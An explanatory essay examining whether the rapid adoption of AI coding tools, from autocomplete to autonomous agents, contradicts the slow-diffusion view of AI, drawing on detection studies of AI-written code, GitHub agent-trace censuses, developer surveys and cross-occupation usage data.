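# Why AI spread faster in software engineering than in other fields, and what that says about slow diffusion

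## What is the slow-diffusion view, and why does software seem not to fit it?

A technology diffuses as its use spreads and people rearrange their work, their firms and sometimes their laws around it. This can take far longer than inventing it did. Factories needed about forty years to get much out of electric power, and computers and the internet also took decades to change how most people work. Many analysts expect the same of artificial intelligence. On this slow-diffusion view, AI's large economic effects will take decades because adoption and reorganisation are slow, even if the technology improves fast.

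Software engineering seems not to fit the slow-diffusion view. The first widely used AI coding tool appeared in June 2022 and suggested code as a programmer typed. Three years later, many programmers were giving whole tasks to tools that worked unattended and returned a proposed change. Whether this is a real counterexample depends on exactly what the view claims.

One of the most discussed statements of the slow-diffusion view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the title doesn't mean that AI is unimportant. They argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as those technologies did.

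### Four stages, each with a speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the advance of AI into four stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Innovation is making products that use those methods. Adoption is when a person, team or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises, and for a disruptive technology it may require new kinds of firms, norms and laws.

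Each stage has its own speed limit, so a burst of invention does not by itself speed up the others. In his slides for a World Bank talk, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan compares the stages roughly as follows. His example of a product is an AI code editor.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests of models) | Researchers herding around popular ideas |
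| Innovation | An AI code editor | Trials with professionals at work | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
| Diffusion | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

The limit on innovation is the least obvious of these, since a small team can build a product on top of an existing model in weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many products only become good through use. They compare AlphaZero, which learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars. The cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving allowed harder roads, and harder roads gave data that improved the driving further. This took over two decades because safety limited how far developers could scale up each round. Ordinary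 products face milder versions of the problem. Much of what a firm knows is unwritten, so a product may have to improve separately inside each organisation, and firms hesitate to share sensitive data with AI companies.

Steve Newman's *Lab vs. Life* (2025), a summary that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, puts this loop near the centre of their argument. Products depend on methods, and both improve through lessons that people can learn only from real use. Newman also notes that someone who expects faster timelines might object that coding may be easier to develop in the lab than other skills. If so, one of the speed limits would not apply to software, but the limits on adoption and diffusion, which concern people and firms, still would.

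For those two stages Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on history, especially electrification. They cite Paul David, who found that electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners who switched to electricity saved little at first. The gains came when they redesigned the whole layout of the factory around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained. They could learn how to do this only by experiment, across many industries. We can't use the analogy to predict how long the delay will be for AI, and starting to use a chatbot doesn't require rebuilding a factory. But the mechanism may carry over. Firms bought the technology long before they reorganised around it, and most of the benefit came from the reorganisation.

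### Safety-critical work and ordinary work

Narayanan and Kapoor separately consider work in which errors have grave consequences, where they think the case for slow diffusion is already strong. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how individuals will behave or fare, in areas such as criminal risk, insurance and child maltreatment. Most of the institutions involved still used decades-old statistical techniques, namely simple regressions on a few hand-picked variables.

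A sepsis prediction tool built by Epic, a hospital software company, shows why caution can be sensible. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so the test data partly contained the answer. In real use, that information arrives too late to help. Regulators often enforce such caution. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act puts strict requirements on high-risk uses. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that diffusion in high-consequence tasks will stay slow, and on the whole they think it should.

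That argument does not apply to most office work, or to most programming. There the case for slow diffusion rests on habit and organisation, because people need time to change their routines, find out what a product is good for and learn where it fails. The essay's main evidence is a survey reported in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024), which gave the first nationally representative US figures on the use of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code). In August 2024, 39% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used it. More than 24% of workers had used it at least once in the previous week, and nearly one in nine used it every workday.

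Narayanan and Kapoor round the headline figure to 40% and set a much smaller one beside it. Because most people used AI infrequently, it touched only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. The corresponding gain in labour productivity was between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. (Each end of that range is a quarter of the matching share of hours, so the estimate amounts to assuming that an hour with AI yields about 25% more.)

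Researchers have long known that people can adopt something without using it much. When the sociologists Ryan and Gross studied hybrid seed corn in Iowa in 1943, they found that adoption had taken more than ten years and that most farmers at first planted only a fraction of their fields with the new corn. For AI, the equivalent of that fraction is the intensity of use, meaning how much of a person's or firm's work involves AI.

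How much people use AI also matters for the popular claim that it has spread faster than any earlier technology. In the survey, generative AI reached 40% of US adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while personal computers reached 20% within three. Narayanan and Kapoor object that PCs were expensive and that the comparison leaves out hours of use. They suggest that AI adoption could even have been much slower by some measures, but they give no figures for hours spent on early PCs, so this is only a possibility. The survey numbers all describe August 2024, before AI tools could do much of a programmer's work unaided.

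### Deployment is not diffusion

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They complained that talk of rapid adoption often confuses diffusion with deployment, which means only that a capability is available to users. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but that does not show how many of them use it, for how long or for what.

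Their most striking example concerns "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They write that almost a year after these models came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had given that figure in August 2025 for free users only; among subscribers to the paid Plus plan it was 7%. Both figures are small for what experts considered a major advance. But use of the thinking models rose sharply after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, which chose between models automatically. Adoption can lag for a long time because people are slow to change or because the product is awkward, and a company can fix an awkward product quickly.

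The guide also criticizes a widely shared chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in about two months, ahead of Instagram, Netflix and others. Early growth was harder for the other services because social networks are of little use until one's friends join, Spotify was at first invitation-only, and Netflix started with a small catalogue and a subscription fee. Two months is also too short for users to have changed how they work. The early users were curious people, and growth slowed once they had all signed up. A year later, ChatGPT had apparently reached only 200 million users.

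Surveys of professionals call for similar caution. The American Medical Association found that a majority of doctors used AI, but its figure included transcribing dictated notes. In 2024, about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

Narayanan and Kapoor at first thought AI feels so fast because of a bias that makes whatever change people are living through seem bigger than the ones they have already absorbed. They later changed their minds. In the 1990s, the price of a computer and a slow connection kept most people off the internet for years, and they learned about it gradually, at work or at a friend's house. AI companies now release new capabilities to everyone at once, so people must keep deciding whether to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this has probably sped up diffusion, though only slightly.

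Proponents of the slow-diffusion view expect slow effects even if AI capabilities keep improving rapidly, so news of a disappointing model or a breakthrough does not count for or against the view. Evidence about how much people use AI and how they reorganise work around it can test the view, which is why a field where use has grown quickly deserves a close look.

### Why some innovations spread faster than others

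The four stages are adapted from an older theory. In his 1962 book *Diffusion of Innovations*, the sociologist Everett Rogers drew together more than 500 studies, including the one on Iowa corn, and named five attributes that affect how fast people adopt something new. Relative advantage is how much better it is than what they have. Compatibility is how well it fits their tools, habits and values. People also adopt it sooner when it is simple to learn, they can try it on a small scale, and they can see its results.

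A plainly useful idea can fail to spread because it is incompatible with what people already believe. Rogers described a two-year campaign to persuade residents of Los Molinos, a Peruvian village, to boil their drinking water. It largely failed, partly because villagers thought of boiled water as something for the sick.

These attributes predict that the same AI model will spread at different speeds in different fields. A programmer can try a suggested line of code, run the program, see the result and delete the line within a minute, all in the editor she already has open. A hospital trying out a sepsis alarm has to train staff, and it learns of failures from what happens to its patients. A lawyer preparing a court filing can try a chatbot as easily as the programmer can, but will find it harder to judge the result, since capable colleagues may disagree about strategy. However, Rogers's list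 cannot be used to predict how large such differences should be. It is also easy to conclude that a technology has all five attributes when one already knows it has spread.

### One small change, from request to release

Following one change through a software team helps show what AI tools do for programmers. Suppose a shop's phone app rejects any postcode that contains a space, and a customer complains.

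Someone on the team writes up the problem as an "issue", an entry in a shared list of things to fix, and a developer takes it on. The team keeps the app's files and their full history in a repository. The developer opens a branch, a parallel version she can change without affecting anyone else's work. She finds the code that checks postcodes, changes it to ignore spaces, and runs some tests. Then she saves the change as a commit, with a one-line description, so that the team can reverse it later.

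Next she opens a pull request, which tells colleagues that the change is ready for review. One of them reads it and asks whether foreign postcodes still work. She adds a second commit to handle them, and he merges the change into the main version. The customer gets the fix only when the team publishes its next release, a numbered version with a list of what has changed.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes this workflow and sorts the AI tools used in it into three generations.

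Autocomplete came first. GitHub, where many developers store and review code, launched Copilot in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. With autocomplete, the developer in the example still has to find the right file. There she types a comment such as "remove spaces", the tool proposes the code, and she accepts or ignores it. When ChatGPT arrived, developers also began asking it about errors and pasting its answers into their files. Copilot and Cursor, a rival code editor, built chat into the editor in September 2023.

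Interactive agents followed in early 2025. The developer now describes the bug in a sentence, and the agent searches the repository, edits several files if necessary, runs the tests and tries again when they fail. The developer watches, approves or rejects the edits, and remains responsible for adding them to the project. Demirer and colleagues call these "sync agents" because the developer and the agent work at the same time.

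With an autonomous agent (their "async agent"), she doesn't have to watch at all. GitHub introduced one on May 19, 2025. She assigns the postcode issue to it as she would to a colleague. The agent starts a virtual computer in the cloud, finds the relevant code, edits and tests it, and puts its commits into a draft pull request. GitHub then notifies her, and she can merge the change or ask for another attempt. The two kinds of agent overlap, since OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can work either way, depending on the size of the task and how closely the developer supervises.

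The generations differ most in how far along the workflow they reach. In Demirer and colleagues' scheme, autocomplete helps only with writing lines of code. Interactive agents write code across whole files and help people prepare commits and pull requests. Autonomous agents produce the commits and pull requests themselves. None of the tools handles the release, and a person still has to review what an agent proposes. In the postcode example, someone must also decide whether the complaint is worth acting on.

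### An exception that the authors grant

Programmers had to work differently with each generation of AI coding tools, moving from typing to supervising to delegating, and all three generations arrived within three years. If the slow-diffusion view is right about how slowly habits and organisations change, most programmers should still have been getting used to autocomplete when agents arrived.

In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's impact on real-world software engineering "appears to be modest". Fourteen months later, in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) called its adoption there "exceptionally rapid". The two judgments are compatible because the first is about AI's effects and the second is about its use. A single fast sector also doesn't refute their view outright, because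 they expected in the original essay that AI's impact would arrive on different timescales in different sectors, and they point out that software has very few regulatory barriers.

But regulation is only one of the obstacles in the slow-diffusion view. Learning curves, unwritten knowledge and the structure of firms should also have slowed programmers down. Either these obstacles are unusually weak in software, or they take effect at a later stage that adoption figures don't measure.

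## How far has AI spread in software work?

Published figures for AI's share of software work run from under 7% to over 90%. They may all be right, because researchers and companies have counted different things: functions, commits, whole projects, people, or the code of a single firm. Figures from different years also cover different tools, with autocomplete and chat in 2024 and mostly agents in 2026.

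Most programmers use AI, and that is fairly easy to establish. But Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about AI's rapid spread are mainly about how intensively people use it, so the most important figures here show how much of the work AI does, and these are harder to get.

### Recognising AI-written code by its style

A developer who accepts an autocomplete suggestion saves it under her own name, and nothing in the repository distinguishes it from the lines she typed. For *Who is using AI to code*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model to recognise AI-written code by its style. The final version, Daniotti (2026), appeared in *Science* in January 2026, and some of its numbers differ from the preprint's.

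To train such a model, they needed functions (self-contained blocks of code that do one job) that they knew had been written by either a person or AI. For the human examples, they took functions in the programming language Python that people had written in 2018, before capable AI models existed, and added some later ones because programming habits change. For the AI examples, they used two language models. The first read a human-written function and described in English what it did, what it took in and what it returned. The second wrote a new function from that description alone.

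For example, if a human wrote a function to check postcodes, this procedure produces a second function that does the same job but is written the way an AI would write it. Because both functions have the same purpose, the classifier has to learn differences in style. Earlier researchers used a single model for both steps, which made the AI's version too similar to the human original.

Given one random AI-written function and one random human-written function, neither of which it had seen before, the classifier rated the AI's as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did somewhat worse on code from newer models and from people's real conversations with chatbots. The preprint's estimate of the AI share of American code in 2020 was 0%, which is reassuring because there was almost nothing to detect that year.

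Daniotti and colleagues applied the classifier to 5 million functions from about 31 million commits, made between 2019 and the end of 2024. The commits came from 100,097 developers in the United States and a sample of 60,000 in five other countries. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of new Python functions in the US, up from about 5% in 2022. *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, from the researchers' institute, the Complexity Science Hub, gives 24% for France, 23% for Germany, 20% for India, 15% for Russia and 12% for China. The US share jumped soon after the launches of Copilot, ChatGPT and the next generation of language models.

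The figures for Russia and China are low partly because OpenAI and Anthropic block access from both countries. The Chinese figure is less certain than the others because many Chinese programmers use a rival platform, Gitee, which the study doesn't cover.

Two and a half years after Copilot's launch, developers who had just joined GitHub got 37% of their functions from AI, compared with 27% for the most experienced. The gap would probably be much bigger if experienced developers' settled habits were a strong obstacle to using AI.

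The published figures replace those in the preprint, which many articles still quote. The preprint used 80 million commits and gave 30.1% for the US, 11.7% for China, 41% for new users and 28% for veterans. The estimated effect on output changed more, from a 2.4% increase in commits in the preprint to 3.6% in the published version.

The method covers only one programming language and only open-source code, so it misses nearly everything that companies write in private. It also has to label each function as written by a human or an AI, when many are a mixture. The most important limit is that the data stop in December 2024, just before agents became common, so the 29% reflects a period when AI suggested code and a person put it in place.

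### Traces that agents leave

Agents are easier to spot than autocomplete. Many read standing instructions from a file in the repository with a name such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. Some add themselves as co-authors of commits. Others put their name in the branch name or label the pull request.

Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much*, compiled nearly 200 such signs for 63 agents and looked for them in 128,018 public projects on GitHub. Each project had at least ten user bookmarks, 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits and some recent activity, which excluded the homework exercises and abandoned experiments that make up much of GitHub. When they checked about 400 flagged files, 400 commits and 400 pull requests by hand, at most 2% of any group were clear mistakes.

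On February 21, 2026, they estimated that between 22% and 29% of the projects had adopted a coding agent. The lower figure is a simple count:

- 15,467 projects (12.1%) contained an agent's files, or had told the version-control system to ignore such files, which suggests that a developer keeps them on her own computer.
- Of the remaining 112,551 projects, 12,951 (11.5%) had no such files but did have commits or pull requests that carried an agent's mark.
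- Together these make 28,418 projects, or 22.2%.

The higher figure corrects for agents that leave no visible commits. Among the projects with agent files, only 61% also had visible agent commits. If the search for commits misses the same proportion of users elsewhere, the 12,951 projects represent 12,951 ÷ 0.61, or about 21,220. Adding the 15,467 gives 28.7% of the sample.

Robbes and colleagues call this a very rough approximation, and it could be wrong in either direction. Some of the 39% with files but no commits may have set up an agent once and never used it, which would make the correction too large. But developers who keep agent files out of the repository may also be more likely to turn off the signature on commits, which would make the correction too small.

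*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), a companion paper by the same team, gives a lower estimate of 15–19%. That estimate comes from an earlier run of the same study and describes mid-October 2025, so the share rose by roughly seven to ten percentage points in four months. Part of the rise may come from better detection, since the team knew of about three dozen agents in October and 63 later. But the later data also date each project's first trace using a single list of signs, and the number of first traces also rises sharply at the start of 2026. Growth had sped up in late February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, and again in mid-May, then slowed somewhat between September and December.

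However, a project counts as having adopted agents if it shows one trace of them since January 2025, even if its developers tried an agent for an afternoon and gave up. Robbes and colleagues also measured intensity, as the share of commits since adoption that carried an agent's mark. Among projects with any such commits, the median share was 6.7%. Among projects with agent files, visible agent commits and at least ten commits since adoption, about a quarter had an agent's mark on more than one in five commits, and 5% had one on more than half.

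These are probably underestimates. Developers can turn the signatures off, and many prefer to inspect an agent's work and commit it themselves. The list of projects also dates from August 2025, so it leaves out newer ones, and young projects are the most likely to use agents. Agent files turned up in 26% of the youngest tenth of projects and 8% of the oldest. Paid programmers may also use agents more than volunteers do, because their employers pay for the tools.

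Large projects were about twice as likely as the smallest to contain agent files (roughly 16% versus 7%), although many people think agents work best on small, new ones. But agents tended to account for a smaller share of commits in large projects. This fits the slow-diffusion view quite well, since established teams adopted agents readily but used them for less of their work.

Adoption also varied widely between organisations. Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot, had agent files in 26% of its repositories, compared with 10% at Google and 2% at HashiCorp, which makes tools for managing cloud computers. ioBroker, a home-automation project, had them in all 48 of its repositories. Some organisations went very quickly from having no agent files to having them in every repository.

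### A census of 180 million repositories

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched a far larger archive of more than 180 million repositories, on GitHub and elsewhere, without selecting for quality. It found 315,426 projects with at least one commit between December 2025 and April 2026 that could be attributed to an AI agent, eleven times as many as Robbes and colleagues found.

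These projects make up less than 0.2% of the 180 million public repositories. Unlike the count of projects, that percentage is uninformative, because most public repositories are copies, exercises or projects that nobody has touched in years, so there was no work in them for an agent to do.

Within the 315,426 projects, the AI-attributed share of commits rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. These figures exclude older kinds of bots, such as those that update dependencies. Some of the rise comes from how the projects were chosen. A project whose first agent commit came in March is also counted in December, when all its commits were human. The rise therefore combines new adoption with heavier use by existing adopters.

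The census is perhaps most useful for showing how much the count depends on the detection method. Khosravani and Mockus found 28,154 commits by Claude Code's own account up to November 2025. When they also searched commit messages for its signature, they found 850,157, thirty times as many. They attributed only 843 commits to Codex, OpenAI's agent, although a separate dataset lists 814,522 of its pull requests. Teams often squash a pull request into a single commit when they merge it, which removes the agent's name.

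Counting only one kind of trace will therefore miss most of the activity and may reverse the ranking of the tools. Khosravani and Mockus also criticize Robbes and colleagues for this, wrongly describing their study as based on pull requests. Robbes and colleagues searched files, commits, branches and labels. Khosravani and Mockus found agent commits in 64% of the projects with Claude's files, close to the 65% that Robbes and colleagues found among projects with visible files for any agent.

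Both studies measure the spread of agents only in public projects where developers left evidence of using them. They can't detect autocomplete or code that a developer copied from a chat window.

### What developers report

Surveys can measure AI use in private code and with tools that leave no trace, if people answer accurately. The best-known series of surveys comes from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of respondents using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025.

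Stack Overflow's survey respondents are volunteers, recruited mainly through its own site, blog and mailing list. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that they may not represent developers worldwide. In 2023, when Stack Overflow's figure was 44%, GitHub reported that 92% of 500 American developers used AI coding tools. GitHub sells such a tool and surveyed a different population, but a 48-point gap is still a reason not to read much into the level found in any single survey.

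Some survey organisations adjust for who responds. JetBrains, which makes code editors, weights its answers by country, employment, programming language and use of its own products. It still cautions in its *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025) that its customers may have been more likely to take part. Respondents also don't always tell the truth. Daniotti and colleagues cite evidence that people under-report AI use at work because they fear being judged for it.

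The headline number also combines daily users with occasional ones. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) covers the 2025 survey, which 49,009 people answered between May 29 and June 23. The most quoted result, 84%, includes people who only planned to use AI. Of all respondents, 79% already used it: 47% daily, 18% weekly, and about 14% monthly or less.

Daily use of agents was much rarer, at 14% in the 2025 survey. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) put it at 37% in April 2026, with developers at 40% and senior executives at 50%. The later figure comes from a short "pulse" survey, which may have drawn different respondents, and it covers agents for any kind of work. Still, a 23-point rise in under a year is too large to dismiss, and it fits the acceleration that Robbes and colleagues saw in early 2026.

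Many programmers use AI every day but doubt what it gives them. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that trust in the tools fell as their use rose. In *Domain expertise still wanted*, a pulse survey from early 2026, lack of trust in the results was the main barrier to learning with AI, cited by 38% of daily users and 47% of weekly users. Only 1% relied on AI alone, and most combined it with technical documentation or other websites.

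In a few surveys, developers report how heavily they use AI. *The Hype Meets the Data* (Askayo, 2026) summarises the State of AI 2026 survey, in which 7,258 web developers estimated what share of their code AI generated. The average was 56%, up from 28% a year earlier. These figures are impressions, since few people keep a tally, and a survey with that name may attract AI enthusiasts. But the same biases presumably affected both years, so the doubling is more believable than either figure.

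### What companies mean by "written by AI"

The highest figures come from AI companies. Anthropic stated in a securities filing in October 2026 that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Earlier company figures were far lower. Robbes and colleagues cite a study by Murali and colleagues at Meta, whose autocomplete tool had generated 8% of the company's code. By spring 2025, Microsoft and Amazon claimed shares that Daniotti and colleagues call remarkably similar to their own figure of 29%. They treat the agreement as a sign that open-source code is representative, but it may be weak evidence because companies may define the share in different ways.

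Any such percentage depends on what the company counts. It might count lines, commits or accepted suggestions, as a share of all new code or only of the code that reaches the finished product. The choice can change the percentage a great deal. In the projects that Robbes and colleagues studied, the median commit with an agent's mark added 31 lines, against 11 for a human's. If agents made 20 of every 100 commits, and each commit were the median size for its kind, agents would add 620 lines and humans 880. AI would then have "written" 20% of the commits and 41% of the lines.

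AI's share of code can also rise without AI replacing any human effort. If a programmer still writes 100 lines a day, as she did before she had an agent, and the agent adds 900 more, AI's share is 90%. Some of those 900 lines may be valuable, and others may be code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

The share of code that AI writes also doesn't measure the share of work it does. If an agent wrote every line of the postcode fix, the company would record it as 100% AI-written, even though people still chose the task and reviewed the result. Typing code was never most of a programmer's job. Mozannar and colleagues, in a study that Robbes and colleagues cite, watched 21 programmers use Copilot and found that they spent 14% of their time writing new code and 22% evaluating suggestions.

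The percentage measures how routinely developers let AI write their code. At 8%, they can work much as before, but at over 90%, they rarely write code by hand and must be spending their days differently. Anthropic's figure is therefore good evidence that work has changed at one company, though that company makes the tool and its staff are hardly typical users.

### The figures in order of date

| Date | What was measured | Result | Source |
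|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | New Python functions by US developers that AI wrote | About 5% | Complexity Science Hub |
| 2023 | Survey respondents using AI tools | 44% | Stack Overflow |
| 2024 | Survey respondents using AI tools | 62% | Stack Overflow |
| End of 2024 | New Python functions by US developers that AI wrote | 29% | Daniotti |
| May–June 2025 | Survey respondents using AI tools | 79% (47% daily) | Stack Overflow, ADTmag |
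| May–June 2025 | Survey respondents using agents daily at work | 14% | Stack Overflow |
| October 2025 | GitHub projects with traces of agents | 15–19% | Robbes and colleagues |
| February 2026 | GitHub projects with traces of agents | 22–29% | Robbes and colleagues |
| March 2026 | AI-attributed commits, in projects with at least one | 6.7% | Khosravani and Mockus |
| April 2026 | Pulse survey respondents using agents daily at work | 37% | Stack Overflow |
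| Spring 2026 | Web developers' estimates of AI's share of their code | 56% | Askayo |
| September 2026 | Anthropic's code contributions that Claude wrote | Over 90% | Anthropic's filing |

Comparisons within a series are the safest. Stack Overflow asked about AI use in the same words from 2023 to 2025, so the rise from 44% to 79% is probably real even if the percentages themselves are off. The 2026 survey isn't directly comparable because it asked about "AI tools or AI agents" at work instead, and Our World in Data notes that it also stopped asking people whether they were developers by profession. The two figures for Python functions can be compared because they come from the same method. The two for GitHub projects can also be compared, with some allowance for the longer list of agents. The rise in daily agent use is less certain because the surveys differed.

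Comparisons across methods are mostly misleading. The 29% of Python functions and the 22–29% of GitHub projects are similar by coincidence, since the first is a share of code and the second is a share of projects where an agent left at least one trace. The spring 2026 figures of 6.7% and 56% do not contradict each other, because the lower one leaves out autocomplete, chat and every agent whose mark a developer removed, while the higher one is web developers' estimate for their own code.

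The rise in the share of AI-written code from 29% at the end of 2024 to over 90% in September 2026 is not a trend, because the first figure covers American open-source programmers and the second covers a single AI company. Nobody has yet published a measurement that tracks this share with the same method from the years of AI autocomplete into late 2026.

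## How far ahead of other fields is software?

A study of GitHub can show that programmers use AI a great deal, but not that they use it more than accountants or doctors do. That comparison requires sources that measure several fields in the same way, and the results of existing ones differ widely. Software accounts for roughly ten times as much AI activity as customer service or finance in one count, while software developers come slightly behind public relations specialists in another.

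### Half of what agents do

The largest lead appears in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Other companies pay to build Anthropic's model, Claude, into their own products through its public API. Each action an agent takes, such as running code, searching a file or sending an email, is one tool call. The researchers drew 998,481 tool calls at random from the API in late 2025 and early 2026. Nearly 50% were for software engineering. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent.

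With almost a million calls, sampling error is negligible, but the classification is less certain. Claude sorted the calls into fields by reading each one with the instructions and conversation around it, and it could answer that the field was impossible to infer. Anthropic checked the labels against internal data where it could, but privacy rules kept its staff from reading the customers' records. Wrong labels probably don't explain a gap this large, because it is usually easy to tell whether an agent is editing code.

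The choice of vendor and the unit being counted matter more. Anthropic's models are especially popular with programmers, and other companies' agents may do a different mix of work. A tool call is also a small unit, and coding agents make a lot of them. To fix the shop's postcode bug, an agent might search the repository, open three files, edit one, run the tests, read the error and edit again. A customer-service agent may only have to look up an order and issue a refund. Suppose, for illustration, that coding tasks take 20 calls on average and all other tasks take five. If coding made up a fifth of tasks, it would account for half of all calls. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample over-represents work with many steps.

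It is also unclear how much of the 50% comes from Claude Code, because the study treats it as a separate source of data but another Anthropic report counts it as part of API traffic. If the sample includes Claude Code, one product made for programmers accounts for some of software's lead. If it doesn't, coding's share of all agent activity at Anthropic was higher than 50%.

In the separate Claude Code data, newer users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Everyone in this comparison had signed up after September 19, 2025, so the most experienced users had reached that level in under five months. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, which suggests that they were still watching it. Anyone who runs 750 sessions in five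 months is an unusually heavy user and may have been more trusting from the start. But if the difference does come from learning, that learning took only months.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one turn in a thousand ran longer than 45 minutes in January 2026. That one-in-a-thousand cutoff had been under 25 minutes the previous October.

### What people ask chatbots for

Software's lead is smaller in ordinary conversations with chatbots, and by some counts it disappears. In the June edition of the Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) classified conversations by what they produced. About a sixth produced code or other technical work, about a third produced documents and other written products, and another third produced explanations, advice and similar answers. These figures cover chat and Cowork, a product for handing Claude longer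 tasks, but not Claude Code.

The March edition gives a figure twice as high. There, Anthropic (2026) matched a million conversations from February to the tasks of different occupations, and 35% belonged to computer and mathematical jobs. The method probably explains much of the difference. When a programmer asks why a test fails, the answer counts as computing work in March and as an explanation in June. Programmers were also leaving the chat window. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the computing share fell by 18% in the chat product and rose by 14% on the API. (The API share had already been high, since eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* gives 44% for coding in an earlier edition.)

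None of these shares accounts for how few programmers there are. The Technology Policy Institute's *Measuring AI Intensity by Occupation* points out that a field's share of AI use means little until it is compared with the field's share of the workforce. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users for its June report, and roughly 30% had computer or mathematical jobs, which is close to those jobs' share of Claude usage. Such jobs make up 4% of US employment. If 4% of workers account for 30% of use and the other 96% account for 70%, use per worker is about ten times higher in computing (30 ÷ 4 = 7.5, against 70 ÷ 96 = 0.73). This figure is rough because it compares Claude users worldwide with US employment, and it covers only one company's customers.

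ChatGPT has a broader range of users, and writing is more prominent in their conversations. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compares chat logs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. OpenAI's researchers had classified more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations as a single task, editing written material. Microsoft's data come from its general chatbot, also called Copilot but separate from GitHub's coding tool. Tomlinson and colleagues found in *Working with AI* (2025) that people in nearly every kind of occupation used it mostly to create, process and communicate information.

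However, chat logs are a poor way to rank occupations. The software that sorts conversations relies on their text and usually has no record of the user's job. If a paralegal tidies a contract and a nurse tidies a care plan, both conversations may be classified as editing, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations whose official task list includes it. Bick and colleagues found that designing computer systems or applications was also among the most over-represented tasks. A marketing manager who asks for a web page may therefore look like a software developer in the logs. Bick and colleagues also compared how AI use was divided among tasks in the three companies' logs and their own survey of workers. No two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement.

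Coding's share of spending is probably well above its share of conversations, although none of these sources measures spending. Anthropic does report the use of tokens, the small units of text by which it charges API customers. In work-related conversations, building an app took more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation took about a fifth as many. Claude Code sessions also ran on Opus, an expensive class of model, 54% of the time, compared with 10% for chat and Cowork.

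### What workers report

In a survey, people can simply state their occupation. Bick, Blandin and Deming have repeated their 2024 survey of American workers every quarter. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, give the share of workers in each group who use generative AI for their job:

| Occupation group | Third quarter 2024 | Second quarter 2025 | Second quarter 2026 |
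|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 54% | 64% | 78% |
| Management | 56% | 50% | 72% |
| Business and financial | 48% | 42% | 60% |
| All workers | 33% | 35% | 45% |

In 2024, managers were as likely to use AI as people in computing. People in computing then pulled ahead by 15 percentage points, but a year later their lead had shrunk to six. If we go only by whether people use AI at all, programmers were not clearly the first to adopt it, and other office workers have stayed fairly close behind.

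The quarterly figures are noisy because each survey wave covers only about 3,500 workers. Bick and colleagues report that AI use in legal occupations fell from 67% to 53% between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, but this probably has more to do with the small number of lawyers surveyed than with lawyers giving up AI.

Bick and colleagues combined four survey waves, from August 2025 to May 2026, to look at narrower occupations. They found that 79% of software developers used generative AI, compared with 81% of computer programmers, whom the official classification lists separately, and 80% of public relations specialists, personal financial advisors and chief executives. Some of these groups may contain as few as 20 respondents, so the order within the top ten means very little. The large differences are between desk jobs like these and work done by hand or in person. Only 11% of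 fast food workers and 10% of licensed practical nurses used generative AI.

They also showed each worker the ten most important tasks of their occupation and asked which ones AI regularly helped with. Software tasks rank high here too, but so do some other tasks. Among workers who design integrated computer systems, 60% use AI for that task. The share is 55% for designing websites and 61% for preparing research reports.

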